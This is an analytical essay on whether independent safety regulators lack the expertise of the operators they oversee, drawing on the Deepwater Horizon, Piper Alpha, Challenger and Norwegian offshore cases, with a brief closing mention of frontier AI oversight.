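# The expertise gap between independent safety overseers and the operators they oversee

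## Why safety oversight is separated from operators, and the objection from expertise

Safety oversight means that people who do not carry out a hazardous activity check its safety. The operator is the organisation that designs, builds or runs the hazardous system, such as a utility with a nuclear reactor, an oil company drilling a well or the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The overseer is any outside body that checks the operator's safety, such as a government regulator, an inspectorate, a public institute or an auditor. An expertise gap exists when the overseer lacks the skill to interpret the facts about a system, even if it has them.

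After a disaster, governments have often placed safety oversight in a body that neither runs nor promotes the technology. Critics argue that such a body will know too little to do the job and will come to rely on the companies it is supposed to check. Some version of this dispute has occurred in nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation.

### The case for separation

The case for separating safety oversight from operators holds even if no operator is reckless. When owners or ministers judge an organisation on output, a precaution immediately takes money from its budget and time from its schedule. But nobody can point to an accident that the precaution prevented, and much of the damage would have fallen on other people.

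Suppose a test costs a company $1 million in lost time and removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. The test prevents $2 million of damage on average, so it is worth doing. But if the company expects to bear only $5 billion of the damage, the test saves it only $500,000 on average, and a manager who does the sum correctly will skip it. After years without an accident, the manager may also come to think the risk is lower than 1 in 10,000.

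After the 2010 blowout of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, President Obama set up an inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. Its report listed nine decisions by BP and its contractors that had raised the risk, all of which had a less risky alternative. Seven of the decisions saved time, and the effect of the other two on time was unclear. The commission chose these decisions because they added risk, so the list cannot show how often the same people chose caution. It is harder to dismiss the commission's wider finding that the industry had spent billions of dollars on technology for drilling in deep water and essentially nothing on new ways of coping with a disaster there.

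A government body that promotes a technology faces similar pressure. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling at the time, also leased out the seabed and collected about $13 billion a year in revenue. The commission found that demand for lease money and industry pressure for quicker permits had often pushed MMS to favour development over safety. In a single 1954 law, Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the tasks of encouraging the nuclear power industry and regulating it. A year later, AEC commissioner Willard Libby warned that the new technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". TÜV Rheinland's *Innovation versus Regulation* quotes this warning alongside the critics' complaint about a fox guarding the henhouse. By 1974, according to the NRC's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the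 two tasks belonged in different agencies.

The main separations are these:

- **US nuclear power.** A law of October 1974 split the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate agency for energy research and development, as Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, recount.
- **UK offshore oil and gas.** After the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 men in 1988, the government moved offshore safety out of the Department of Energy and into the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, where a new division opened in April 1991, as Barrell (1992) records.
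- **US offshore oil and gas.** In May 2010, a month after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, the government ordered the division of MMS into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue, which it announced in the Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010).
- **Japanese nuclear power.** After the Fukushima accident, a new Nuclear Regulation Authority took over in September 2012 from an agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, a change that World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over* describes.

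In the two offshore cases and in Japan, operators had never officially overseen themselves; BP, for example, did not issue its own drilling permits. Reformers removed the government overseer's stake in output. The AEC came closest to overseeing itself, since it had its own military and production work as well as a duty to promote civilian reactors. This matters for the objection from expertise because an inspector in a ministry that sells drilling leases is already separate from the rig's operation. Moving that inspector to another ministry may change the inspector's loyalties considerably without much affecting what they know.

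Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended moving safety oversight out of Britain's energy department. Some saw a conflict of interest in the department's responsibility for both production and safety, as the trade news site Energy Voice notes. But when the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, presented the inquiry's report to the House of Commons, he said that Cullen had not based the recommendation on independence and had found no evidence that the department put production first (Hansard, 1990). Wakeham was defending his own department, which is a reason for some caution, although he published the report the same day and members could check what he said. On his account, Cullen's main complaint was that the old system put too little weight on auditing how the company managed safety. A government can therefore have good reasons to move oversight even where nobody has shown that the old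 overseer was biased.

### The objection in four premises

Critics of separation rarely set their argument out in full. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Judging whether a hazardous system is safe takes facts and skill that come mainly from building and running it.
2. Separation cuts the overseer off from both.
3. The overseer must therefore take data, staff and judgement from the operator.
4. An overseer so dependent on the operator is not independent in substance, so separation costs knowledge and buys little.

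Each step is plausible, and each needs more than it first appears to.

**Facts and skill come mainly from building and running the system.** This is true only if people outside the operator have no good way to acquire the skill, and if judging a system takes much the same abilities as making one. Some know-how is certainly tacit, meaning that people gain it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. After the Macondo blowout, the National Commission found that government depends on private companies' equipment and expertise to contain a runaway well. But it also found that the Department of Energy and the national laboratories, which were not in the drilling business, had skills in areas such as image processing and stress analysis that were instrumental in diagnosing the failed blowout preventer, the device that should have sealed the well. The operator also doesn't always have the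 knowledge in-house. Offshore companies had come to contract out many of the tasks on which a well's safety depends, so an overseer who looked only at the company holding the lease could miss the contractors who had the skill.

The premise that separation cuts the overseer off requires that some channel was open before the change and closed after it. But a legal power to enter a site or demand documents can survive a reorganisation, and staff can move with their work. Congress seems to have had the danger in mind in 1974. The law, whose text is available online from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, calls for the split to proceed while "assuring adequacy of technical and other resources" for each side. Wakeham likewise planned to transfer his department's safety directorate together with its specialist staff. If the same engineers continue their work in the new agency, no expertise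 has been lost yet. The premise is stronger as a claim about what happens later, as the technology changes and the overseer's staff no longer work alongside the people changing it. To establish that, a critic would need to show that overseers' skills decline faster after separation than they would have in the old agency.

The objection from expertise assumes that the overseer must take data, staff and judgement from the operator. That is true only if the overseer cannot run its own tests, hire from elsewhere or commission analysis from a third party. Sometimes the overseer lacks data that a rule could supply, and the obstacle is political. MMS once proposed to make companies report more about offshore incidents, but gave up after the industry objected and the White House budget office accepted the complaints about cost. As a result, US law did not require companies to report near misses or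 uncontrolled releases of oil and gas.

Staff are harder to get, because the operators want the same people. Wakeham described "stiff competition" for specialists and said that his department had raised their pay by 23 per cent, which suggests that the government could have recruited them sooner by paying more. Judgement is the most serious thing to borrow from an operator. An overseer can accept a company's measurements and still draw its own conclusion, but if it also accepts the company's interpretation of them, it has largely let the company decide.

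An overseer can depend on an operator for information and still reach its own conclusions. Courts depend on evidence from the parties, and financial auditors depend on a company's own books, yet few people conclude that a judge or an auditor can never be independent. Dependence can compromise an overseer's conclusions if it cannot check the information it receives, or if it fears losing access if it challenges the operator. Its staff may also come to see the world as the operator does, which is one route to regulatory capture, where an overseer comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Critics who argue that a dependent overseer is not independent in substance have to show that one of these conditions holds and that separation does not make it less likely.

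The claim that separation "buys little" also needs support, because an overseer who knows less than the operator can still be useful. One of the nine risky decisions at Macondo was to run no further diagnostics after a pressure test gave troubling results that nobody had explained. The people on the rig had the results and knew far more about the well than any official in Washington. An outsider with modest skill, no interest in the schedule and the power to stop work could have asked for an explanation before the job went on. The objection keeps some force here, because an outsider might not have recognised that the results were odd. Still, noticing an unexplained reading takes much less skill than drilling the well.

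### Two conclusions from the same argument

People who accept some or all of the objection from expertise can reach very different conclusions. The strong conclusion is that governments should leave oversight with the organisation, or at least the agency, that has the knowledge. The weak conclusion is that governments should separate oversight from operators and pay for the expertise it needs.

The strong conclusion holds only if all four premises are true at close to full strength, the lost knowledge matters more than the conflict of interest that separation removes, and the loss can't be repaired at any price a government would pay. The weak conclusion requires only a real gap that money and legal powers can narrow. Much of the critics' evidence, such as vacant posts, poor pay and inspectors with too little expertise, supports the weak conclusion at least as well as the strong one.

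The National Commission took the weak line. It found "a deepening deficit of technical expertise" in federal oversight of offshore drilling. KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011) reports that its co-chairman, Bob Graham, said regulators had been "consistently outmatched". To make oversight both more independent and more skilled, the Commission wanted a safety agency with its own legal authority, a director with an engineering or other technical background serving a term of five or six years, and pay scales for technical staff like those of the NRC. Industry fees would cover the cost. Companies already paid about $10 million a year in inspection fees, some 3 per cent of the budget of the agency that had replaced MMS.

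In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that put offshore leasing and offshore safety back into one bureau. One stated reason was that having two bureaus with an overlapping workforce had limited the department's ability to send specialists where it needed them. The order stops well short of making oil companies their own inspectors, and revenue collection remains separate. Democrats and environmentalists have objected that the merger undoes key reforms from after 2010 (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

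The order also rests on an account of the disaster that is only partly correct. It attributes the root causes mainly to operational failures by companies and plays down faults in the organisation of MMS. The National Commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but it also found that MMS's mixed goals had weakened the agency and left it more open to outside pressure. On expertise, the order gives no example of the division making an inspection or a permit review worse.

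An overseer can share a government body with an industry's promoters, with all the conflicts of interest that brings, and still not gain the expertise that was supposed to compensate for them. MMS ran short of expertise while it still handled both leasing and safety, and the UK energy department seems to have done so too. In the 1990 debate, the Labour MP Frank Dobson said that the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of Piper Alpha, and quoted Cullen's judgement that inspectors were "inadequately trained, guided and led". Wakeham replied with later and larger staff numbers and did not dispute Dobson's comparison of inspectors to installations. Neither agency was part of an oil company, so these cases don't show what a well-informed safety department within an operator might achieve.

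The question has returned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the companies that develop these models also hold most of the facts about them and much of the skill needed to evaluate them. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, now have to judge the models from outside, with staff the developers would often like to hire.

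## Missing facts, missing skill and shared ignorance

The first premise of the objection from expertise is that the facts and skill come mainly from building and running the system. This treats three different conditions as one. An overseer may lack a fact that the operator has, which economists call information asymmetry. An overseer may have the fact but lack the skill to interpret it, which is the expertise gap. Or the overseer and the operator may both lack the knowledge.

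An invented case shows the difference. A gas platform has a safety valve that must close within ten seconds if the pressure rises too far. A government inspector reviews the valve's records every year and has the power to stop production. The valve has a dangerous fault, but the inspector passes it. This could happen in the following ways:

- **Missing facts.** In one test the valve took 25 seconds to close. A manager repeated the test until the valve passed and kept the slow result out of the file.
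- **Missing skill.** The file is complete. It gives a closing time of nine seconds, along with a pressure trace that has a small step in the middle. An experienced valve engineer would see from the step that the valve is starting to stick. The inspector sees only the nine seconds.
- **Shared ignorance.** The valve has passed every test and no expert would find anything odd in the file. But one supplier has changed the rubber in the seal, and another has changed a chemical that the platform injects into the gas. In cold weather the new chemical makes the new rubber swell. Each supplier tested its own product, and nobody tested the two together.

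### Missing facts

The standard economic account of regulation is about missing facts. A principal (here the overseer) relies on an agent (the operator) that knows more and wants something different. Hidden information is what the operator knows about its own situation, such as how worn a valve is. Hidden action is what the operator does out of sight, such as skipping maintenance. *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly* (Hiriart and Thomas, 2015) models a company that has both advantages. The regulator sees production costs but can't tell whether they are low because the plant is cheap to run or because the managers work hard. It also can't see how much the company invests in preventing accidents.

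The usual remedies are inspection, a duty to disclose and penalties. Suppose replacing the valve would cost $400,000 and inspectors would discover a hidden test result one time in ten. A manager who cares only about money will hide the result unless the fine is more than $4 million. If inspectors would discover it half the time, a fine of just over $800,000 is enough. Inspection can therefore work even if it is patchy, as in the models Holmstrom (1979) describes, where a monitor has only some chance of catching shirking. A duty to disclose also helps, because the inspector then has to prove only that the manager hid a result, which is easier than proving the valve was dangerous.

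None of this takes much engineering skill. *Are Floodings Preventable under Moral Hazard and Limited Liability?* (Nieto-Cerezo, Patelli and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a nuclear plant's sea wall whose quality the regulator can't observe. If the operator expects to pay for three quarters of any flood damage, it builds the equivalent of a 7.06-metre wall. If it expects to pay for all the damage, it builds the equivalent of a 7.20-metre wall, which is what the regulator would have chosen.

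But a flood could bankrupt the operator. Capping the fine in the model to keep the operator solvent lowers the wall's height to 7.01 metres, against a best height of 7.36, and leaves the public with the remaining 0.9 per cent chance that a tsunami would come over the top. The exact heights depend on assumed costs. In general, a penalty deters less once the damage exceeds what the company can pay, as it easily could in the most hazardous industries. The scheme reduces what the regulator needs to know, but the regulator still has to know roughly how much damage a flood would do.

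### Missing skill

Fines and disclosure duties don't help an inspector who has the pressure trace but can't interpret it. That inspector lacks tacit knowledge, a concept Michael Polanyi introduced. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) shows that scientists can pass on this knowledge through personal contact even when published reports fail to convey it.

His example is a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal, which physicists express as a quality factor. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University reported factors of up to 400 million at room temperature. Nobody outside Moscow could get much above 50 million, and some Western scientists began to doubt the Russian results. In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow scientist then spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow group still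 failed after three weeks of trying twenty ways to suspend one crystal. They passed 100 million in June 1999, during another visit from the same Moscow scientist.

By watching him, they had learned to spend days making tiny changes to the set-up. Before, they would have accepted a reading that repeated over a morning. They had also learned to hang the crystal from a very short thread. The Russians had already disclosed the short thread in a published diagram, but this hadn't helped, because readers could easily take the diagram for a schematic drawing.

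Collins distinguishes five kinds of tacit knowledge. Some of it people conceal, or leave out of print for lack of space, and a legal duty to disclose could extract that kind. The other four are harder to extract:

- One person doesn't realise that the other needs telling, and the other doesn't know what to ask.
- People can point to the thing but can't describe it.
- Neither person realises that a habit matters.
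- People can do something without knowing how they do it, as when they speak their native language grammatically.

Tacit knowledge was only part of the reason for the delay. The Russians had also hinted that their crystals might be special. Once the Glasgow group had learned the skill, it transferred fairly well to another laboratory. By September 1999 one of them had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The skill could not be learned from journals, but learning it took only a few weeks of working side by side, spread over a year.

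After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian results were right, long before they could reproduce them. So they could judge the work before they could do it, but they did so largely by judging the people. When the Moscow scientist told them that a crystal he had left in Glasgow was worse than he had said, they went on believing him. They turned out to be right, but most people would worry if an inspector trusted an oil company in this way.

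*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) offers a less personal way to judge work that one can't do. It distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with those who do it. People acquire interactional expertise through long immersion in specialists' conversation. Peer reviewers and managers of technical projects depend on it.

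Collins, a sociologist, spent nearly a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He eventually passed as one of them in a test of written answers, although the test excluded mathematical questions and the organisers edited the answers to remove signs of style. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced background noise to the required level, so only the extra length was still needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power-recycling, a technique the large detectors would need, and learned that it had not. He then asked whether the new configuration could bring new sources of noise. Barish replied, "Of course", though he thought such noise was a problem that hard work could solve, not a fundamental obstacle.

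This is close to what a good inspector does. Collins knew which question would expose a gap in the argument, though he didn't redo any physics. He was drawing on the views of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist. He denied that his performance gave him any right to overrule Barish, who had to take responsibility for the decision. An overseer, however, does have to make decisions, and Collins suspected that interactional expertise would count for more if the science concerned a public danger.

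Collins and Evans think interactional expertise would fade without continued contact with practitioners, although they say this needs testing. They also warn that people often believe they understand a technical field when they don't. One check they suggest is whether a person can tell, without explanation, which publications the specialists take seriously.

The philosopher Mads Goddiksen thinks the distinction between interactional and contributory expertise is useful, but that its inventors have drawn it vaguely and inconsistently (Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*). Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, admit that they haven't settled where the boundary lies. Peer reviewers, for example, rely mainly on interactional expertise but clearly contribute to science. This vagueness matters little for oversight, because an inspector's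 work is much like a reviewer's. The sociologist John Downer raises a more serious challenge by claiming that regulators of complex technologies face an unavoidable barrier. AI raises another, because some of its opacity may remain even after full disclosure.

### Shared ignorance

Both the economic account and the study of tacit knowledge assume that somebody understands the hazard. Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen (2015), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, argue that often nobody does. Regulation has traditionally meant getting companies to reveal what they know. Under uncertainty, when people can't anticipate what might happen, let alone give it a probability, the company has nothing to reveal. A penalty for hiding a danger has no effect on a company that is unaware of it. Liability for accidents gives the company a reason to look for dangers but no information about where to look.

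Sabel and colleagues think such hazards are spreading because companies increasingly combine complex parts from independent suppliers. General Motors fitted an airbag that worked as intended on its own, but a faulty ignition switch could turn it off just as a crash occurred. Weaknesses in the company's error-detection system delayed discovery of the problem by a decade.

Past failure rates are a poor guide to new combinations of conditions. The Gulf of Mexico has about 50,000 offshore wells, but only 41 are high-temperature, high-pressure wells like Macondo. One blowout could mean a rate of 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 41, depending on which wells count as similar, and the databases omit details, such as the rock formations, that might settle which do. Warner, who advises New Zealand's maritime regulator, raises the same difficulty in *Recognising, Responding, Readying* (2025) for regulators who choose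 their priorities by analysing past patterns.

Sabel and colleagues propose, as a remedy, that the regulator make companies search their own operations for hazards and explain how they will test their precautions. Because that search will miss some hazards, they say the regulator should also make sure that companies report small failures, trace the causes and warn others who might have the same problem.

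Pooled reports revealed a pattern in Norway's offshore oil and gas leaks that a single company would have struggled to see, because there were so few leaks across the whole industry. The industry's trade association and main operators studied 33 leaks between 2008 and 2012. Equipment failure caused only 20 per cent of them, while people working on the equipment caused 60 per cent. Most of the faulty work went wrong in preparation, for example because someone used an out-of-date drawing that didn't match the installed equipment.

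Their evidence that ignorance was shared is weaker. In May 2010 gas rose up a well in Norway's Gullfaks field, and only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe. Norway already had strict liability and a well-regarded regulator, so Sabel and colleagues reasonably conclude that these were not enough. But they also report that the failures were strikingly similar to those behind a near miss on the Snorre A platform in 2004. The industry and its regulator could have learned about the hazard from that incident and did not. Gullfaks is therefore a poor example of shared ignorance, though it is a good argument for better incident reporting.

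### Which remedy works on which condition

The valve case shows why a cure for one condition can fail on another.

| Remedy | Slow test kept out of the file | Step in the pressure trace | Chemical that swells the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty, spot checks and fines | Works if the expected fine exceeds the saving | No effect, since the trace is already in the file | No effect, since there is no result to disclose |
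| Inspector with long experience among valve engineers | Some help: may notice that a test is missing | Works | Some help: may ask whether anyone has tested the new parts together |
| Pooled reports of small failures | Some help if the crew reports what the manager hid | Some help: past failures may show what the step means | Works once a valve sticks somewhere and someone investigates |

The remedies also depend on each other. An unskilled inspector doesn't know which facts to demand, so missing skill leads to missing facts. Pooled reporting needs some compulsion, because companies fear for their reputations and trade secrets. In Norway, where taking part is voluntary, some companies don't let their managers join the discussions. A company that knew about a danger has an incentive to claim afterwards that nobody did, so an overseer needs the power to check the company's files even when the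 ignorance looks genuine.

Too much punishment, though, can make shared ignorance worse, so penalties have to fall mainly on concealing problems. A crew that expects a fine for every sticking valve will report fewer of them. US airlines and their regulator dealt with this by promising lenient treatment to employees who report departures from standard procedure.

### Ignorance and capture

All three conditions concern what an overseer can know, whereas capture concerns what the overseer is trying to do. The inspector who passes the valve because they don't understand the step may be entirely honest. Norway's offshore regulator is a real example of honest failure. It didn't get companies to learn from the Snorre A incident, even though Sabel and colleagues judge that outside interests had not captured it.

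The opposite case is an expert regulator who serves the industry. In the sea-wall model of Nieto-Cerezo and colleagues, the regulator knows more than parliament about the damage a flood would do. It also values each euro of the operator's profit at 80 cents of public benefit, while parliament values it at 60. It therefore sets a lower limit on fines than parliament would want, and the operator builds a weaker wall. The model assumes this bias, so it can't show how common the bias is. In the model, more training for such a regulator would be wasted. Parliament does better to restrict the regulator's choices, even though this makes less use of the regulator's knowledge.

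A single bad decision rarely reveals which problem an overseer has. Over many decisions, an ignorant inspector working alone should sometimes pass bad valves and sometimes reject good ones, while a captured inspector should err mostly in the company's favour. But if the ignorant inspector asks the company what the trace means, the mistakes will favour the company too. A pattern of lenient decisions is therefore weak evidence of capture unless the overseer had another way to interpret what it saw.

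### What premise 1 establishes

The premise is strongest for facts. The operator's work produces the test results, maintenance logs and near-miss reports, so the overseer will usually have to get them from the operator. But the law can require the operator to hand them over, and their origin doesn't prevent others from using them.

The premise is right that documents are often not enough to teach skill. But the inspector only needs to recognise the step in the trace and press for an explanation, and people can learn to do this through long contact with valve engineers. Some useful judgements don't require such long experience. Collins and colleagues point out that people living near the Sellafield nuclear site in England had good reason to doubt official reassurances because they knew the same institution had been less than open before.

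The relevant skill may also belong to people who work for neither the operator nor the overseer. After the Chernobyl accident contaminated pastures in Cumbria, official scientists focused on radioactive decay, soil and vegetation, and overlooked what local farmers knew about sheep. An overseer free to consult widely might find such people sooner than an operator would.

The objection that independent overseers know less than operators is weakest when nobody has foreseen the hazard, because the operator then has no greater knowledge of it. The operator's crew may well be the first to see a valve stick, but an overseer that receives reports from every platform is better placed to notice that valves with the same seal are sticking elsewhere.

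## Whether distance from the operator costs the overseer knowledge

The second premise of the objection from expertise is that separation cuts the overseer off from facts and skill. The fourth is that an overseer who borrows facts and skill is not independent in substance. NASA's space shuttle program is a useful test of these premises because the agency had safety bodies with different degrees of separation from its engineers, and none of them stopped the fault that destroyed Challenger.

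### The dilemma of closeness

Regulation scholars at the London School of Economics have worked on this problem since the early 1990s and describe it as a dilemma. An overseer close to an industry can draw on the industry's technical and operational expertise, but closeness also brings shared careers and a shared outlook, which can lead to capture. An overseer that keeps its distance is more credible to the public but knows less.

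Four kinds of remedy have kept returning over those three decades:

- **Technical design.** Engineers build safe behaviour into the equipment, which leaves less for an inspector to check. The dead man's handle, which stops an electric train if the driver lets go, dates from the late nineteenth century.
- **Better regulators.** Governments bind regulators with codes of conduct, bring in new kinds of expert, such as ethicists, or put another body above them. In 1993 the American judge Stephen Breyer called for a "super-regulator" to make US risk regulation more consistent.
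- **Public participation.** Citizens' juries, town hall meetings and "challenge panels" question what regulators decide.
- **Liability and criminal law.** Courts can hold a company liable without proof of intent, or change the evidence they require. In the 1960s some US state supreme courts stopped requiring another doctor's testimony to prove medical negligence.

None of these has settled the matter, and the same scholars think the dilemma is unlikely to be resolved in the next thirty years. The medical rulings are the most relevant to the problem of expertise. When a patient needed one doctor to testify against another, the profession controlled the knowledge needed to rule against it. The courts removed that dependence, but doctors then began to practise more defensively. A super-regulator has the opposite weakness, since it is even further from the equipment than the regulators it is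 supposed to correct.

An overseer can be close to an operator in one way and distant in another, although the dilemma is framed as if closeness were a single quantity. A regulator could have its own building and staff and still receive live readings from every valve on an oil platform, while a safety office down the corridor from the engineers might see only their summaries. This suggests that a government could make the overseer's employment and budget independent of the operator without cutting off the overseer's access to data.

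### NASA's safety bodies before Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters had failed in unusually cold weather and let hot gas through. NASA had kept flying the shuttle despite O-ring damage on earlier flights.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported later that year, described three sets of safety bodies:

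| Body | Position | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, reliability and quality assurance offices | Internal, at headquarters and the space centres | At two centres, offices answered to the managers whose work they checked |
| Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel | Internal, with most members from one NASA centre | Lapsed by 1981, as test flights gave way to regular operation |
| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | External, created by Congress after the Apollo fire of 1967 | Could only advise; its staff were NASA employees, as up to four of its nine members could be |

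Being inside NASA did not give the safety offices much knowledge of the boosters. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One staff member spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The Johnson Space Center, which managed the shuttle programme, had many safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in the hardware of the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters.

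In 1983 NASA also stopped requiring Marshall to report most of its safety problems and trends to the programme's managers at Johnson. Johnson's director of safety had submitted the change, which he later described as an attempt to streamline the system. Over the next two years, the only copy of Marshall's monthly problem lists sent to Johnson went to an engineer in the flight control division.

Marshall's quality office had the data. During the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found only one case of O-ring trouble in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half of the missions had such trouble. Nobody in the office put the figures together. Its director, Wiley Bunn, told investigators that if they had, "the data just jumps off the page at you." Seeing the pattern required little skill, but the office was short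 of staff and reported to the director in charge of developing the hardware.

The external panel did no better. It looked into the shuttle's brakes, tyres, spare parts and rocket nozzles, among other things, but the commission found no indication that it had ever examined the design of the booster joints or their problems in flight. The panel's nine part-time advisers could not look at everything, and the commission did not blame them.

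The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these bodies in 1990 and attributed their failure to two features of their relations with NASA. The first was autonomy. NASA and its contractors ran the work themselves, which made it hard for outsiders to discover, monitor or investigate hazards. The second was interdependence, meaning that the overseer and the overseen need each other. This weakened the internal offices, which relied on the organisation they were checking. Congress and NASA also depended on each other, which blunted the external panel's efforts to make NASA comply.

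Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, reports that the shuttle had 60 million parts and that its reviewers received more information than they could absorb. They therefore relied on briefings from the engineers responsible for each part, and "could only challenge what was presented to them." An overseer in that position ends up judging the engineers more than their technical work, which is known as second-order regulation. According to Vaughan, the House Committee on Science and Technology also concluded from its own inquiry that administrators and regulators knew only what the engineers told them.

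Before each launch, NASA brought in people from outside the engineering group whose only job was to find flaws in the group's analysis, and they criticised it aggressively. But they were testing whether the argument followed from the evidence in front of them, and had no independent way to find out that one of its basic assumptions was wrong.

The engineers knew that the boosters worked but did not fully understand why, and they were not hiding what they knew. Vaughan checked NASA's rules and found that the managers had followed them, although the Presidential Commission thought they had broken them. Each time a booster came back damaged, the engineers found a local cause, fixed it and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The next few flights often came back clean. Over several years the engineers came to accept increasing damage, a process that Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

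An overseer who relies on the operator's judgement can therefore adopt the operator's honest mistakes. In July 1985 the project unintentionally misled Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA, when it told him it had dealt with O-ring erosion by raising the pressure used in a leak test. The Presidential Commission later concluded that the higher pressure had probably caused erosion by blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings. Engineers had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded.

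### An invented example of two imperfect checks

An outsider who knows less than an insider can still add to what the insider reports. Suppose that a machine has 100 serious defects. An insider who works on it every day finds 80 but reports only 32, because the others would delay the schedule or have come to seem normal. An outsider finds only 30 but reports them all.

On their own, the two are about equally useful. The insider's greater knowledge is worth having only if the insider reports at least 37.5 per cent of what they find, or 30 out of 80.

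The insider and the outsider together report many more defects than either does alone. If their failures to report are unrelated, the chance that neither reports a given defect is 0.68 × 0.70, or about 48 per cent, so together they report about 52 of the 100. The outsider adds about 20 of these. Most of them, about 14, are defects that the insider knew about but did not report, and only 6 are new to both the insider and the operator.

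Now suppose that the outsider examines only what the insider passes on. The outsider can confirm some of the 32 reported defects but can't add any, so the total stays at 32. Training the outsider doesn't change this total. If the outsider's skill doubled, so that they would find 60 defects on their own, the two together would report about 73 if the outsider had separate data, but still 32 if the outsider saw only the insider's reports.

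The result of 52 also depends on the insider and the outsider missing defects for unrelated reasons. If the insider has already reported all 30 of the outsider's defects, the total is again 32. If the insider has reported none of them, it is 62. The total is likely to be closer to 32 if the outsider learned the trade from the operator, uses the operator's tests and worries about the same things.

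The outsider could add more than this if their presence leads the insider to report more. If the insider starts reporting 60 per cent of the known defects because somebody else might find them, the insider reports 48 and the two together report about 64. But an insider who resents the outsider, or assumes the outsider will catch whatever matters, may report less.

An overseer therefore needs at least some data that the operator has not selected. It could run its own tests, take readings directly from the equipment, or hear from workers and other operators. Access to the operator's raw records is cheaper and would have been enough to show the O-ring trend, which only required counting the flights with damage. But raw records contain only what the operator decided to measure, and a machine with 60 million parts produces far too many records for anyone to read. An overseer would do better to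 follow a few critical parts closely.

The example supports part of the fourth premise, since an overseer that gets all its information from the operator adds very little. But most overseers have another source, and in the example even a modest one increases the number of reported defects by more than half.

### What outsiders learned from NASA's records

The Presidential Commission, itself an outside overseer, had the same trouble. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) shows how it misread NASA even though it could demand any document on the boosters. The commission had three months. It recruited government investigators who conducted 160 interviews, but their briefings to the commissioners left out much of the detail and context. Fifteen working engineers had joined a conference call about the launch the night before, but the commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed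 launching.

Vaughan started from the commission's conclusions, then went back to the hearing transcripts and NASA's own procedures. In her thirteenth month of work, she discovered that the actions thought to be violations had followed NASA's rules. Her sources eventually included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. She did not interview the five main NASA managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask them something new, and she published her book in 1996.

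She sent the draft to the people she had interviewed at NASA and its contractor, and their corrections were mostly minor. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the launch, objected that she made them "sound like puppets." Their agreement counts for less because her account was kinder to most of them than the commission's had been. The people on the conference call had been in three different places, and neither NASA nor the contractor had ever brought them together afterwards to work out what had happened. Until they read her draft, they knew only what had gone on in their own room and what others had said on the line.

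An outsider had worked out something about the operator that nobody inside it knew. Her distance from the operator limited her understanding at first, but documents and long interviews made up for it. However, the work took her ten years and relied on records that a presidential inquiry had made public. An overseer deciding whether a launch should go ahead next week has neither that much time nor the records that an inquiry would release after a disaster.

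After the Challenger shuttle accident, NASA created a safety office at headquarters, but it did not have direct authority over safety work across the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's safety staff still depended for funding on the programmes and centres they were supposed to check. Congress's auditors had warned in 1990 that this dependence could limit what safety managers could do. A committee of the National Academies also found that neither the headquarters office nor the safety offices at the centres had enough technical expertise to oversee the shuttle's software.

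NASA's history is also evidence for the second premise, since the agency lost much of its ability to judge technical work as it did less of that work itself. During the Apollo programme in the 1960s, NASA did most of its own engineering, and Vaughan reports that even top administrators kept in close touch with the technology. It later contracted out more of the work, and many of its engineers became supervisors of contractors, with a great deal of paperwork. In 1996 it began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, experienced engineers changed jobs, less experienced ones took over the monitoring, and the agency dropped tens of thousands of mandatory inspections.

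But NASA lost its operating knowledge through lack of practice, and a government can separate safety oversight from the operator without causing that. NASA still owned the shuttle and decided when it flew, so it had all of an operator's incentives while it was losing this knowledge.

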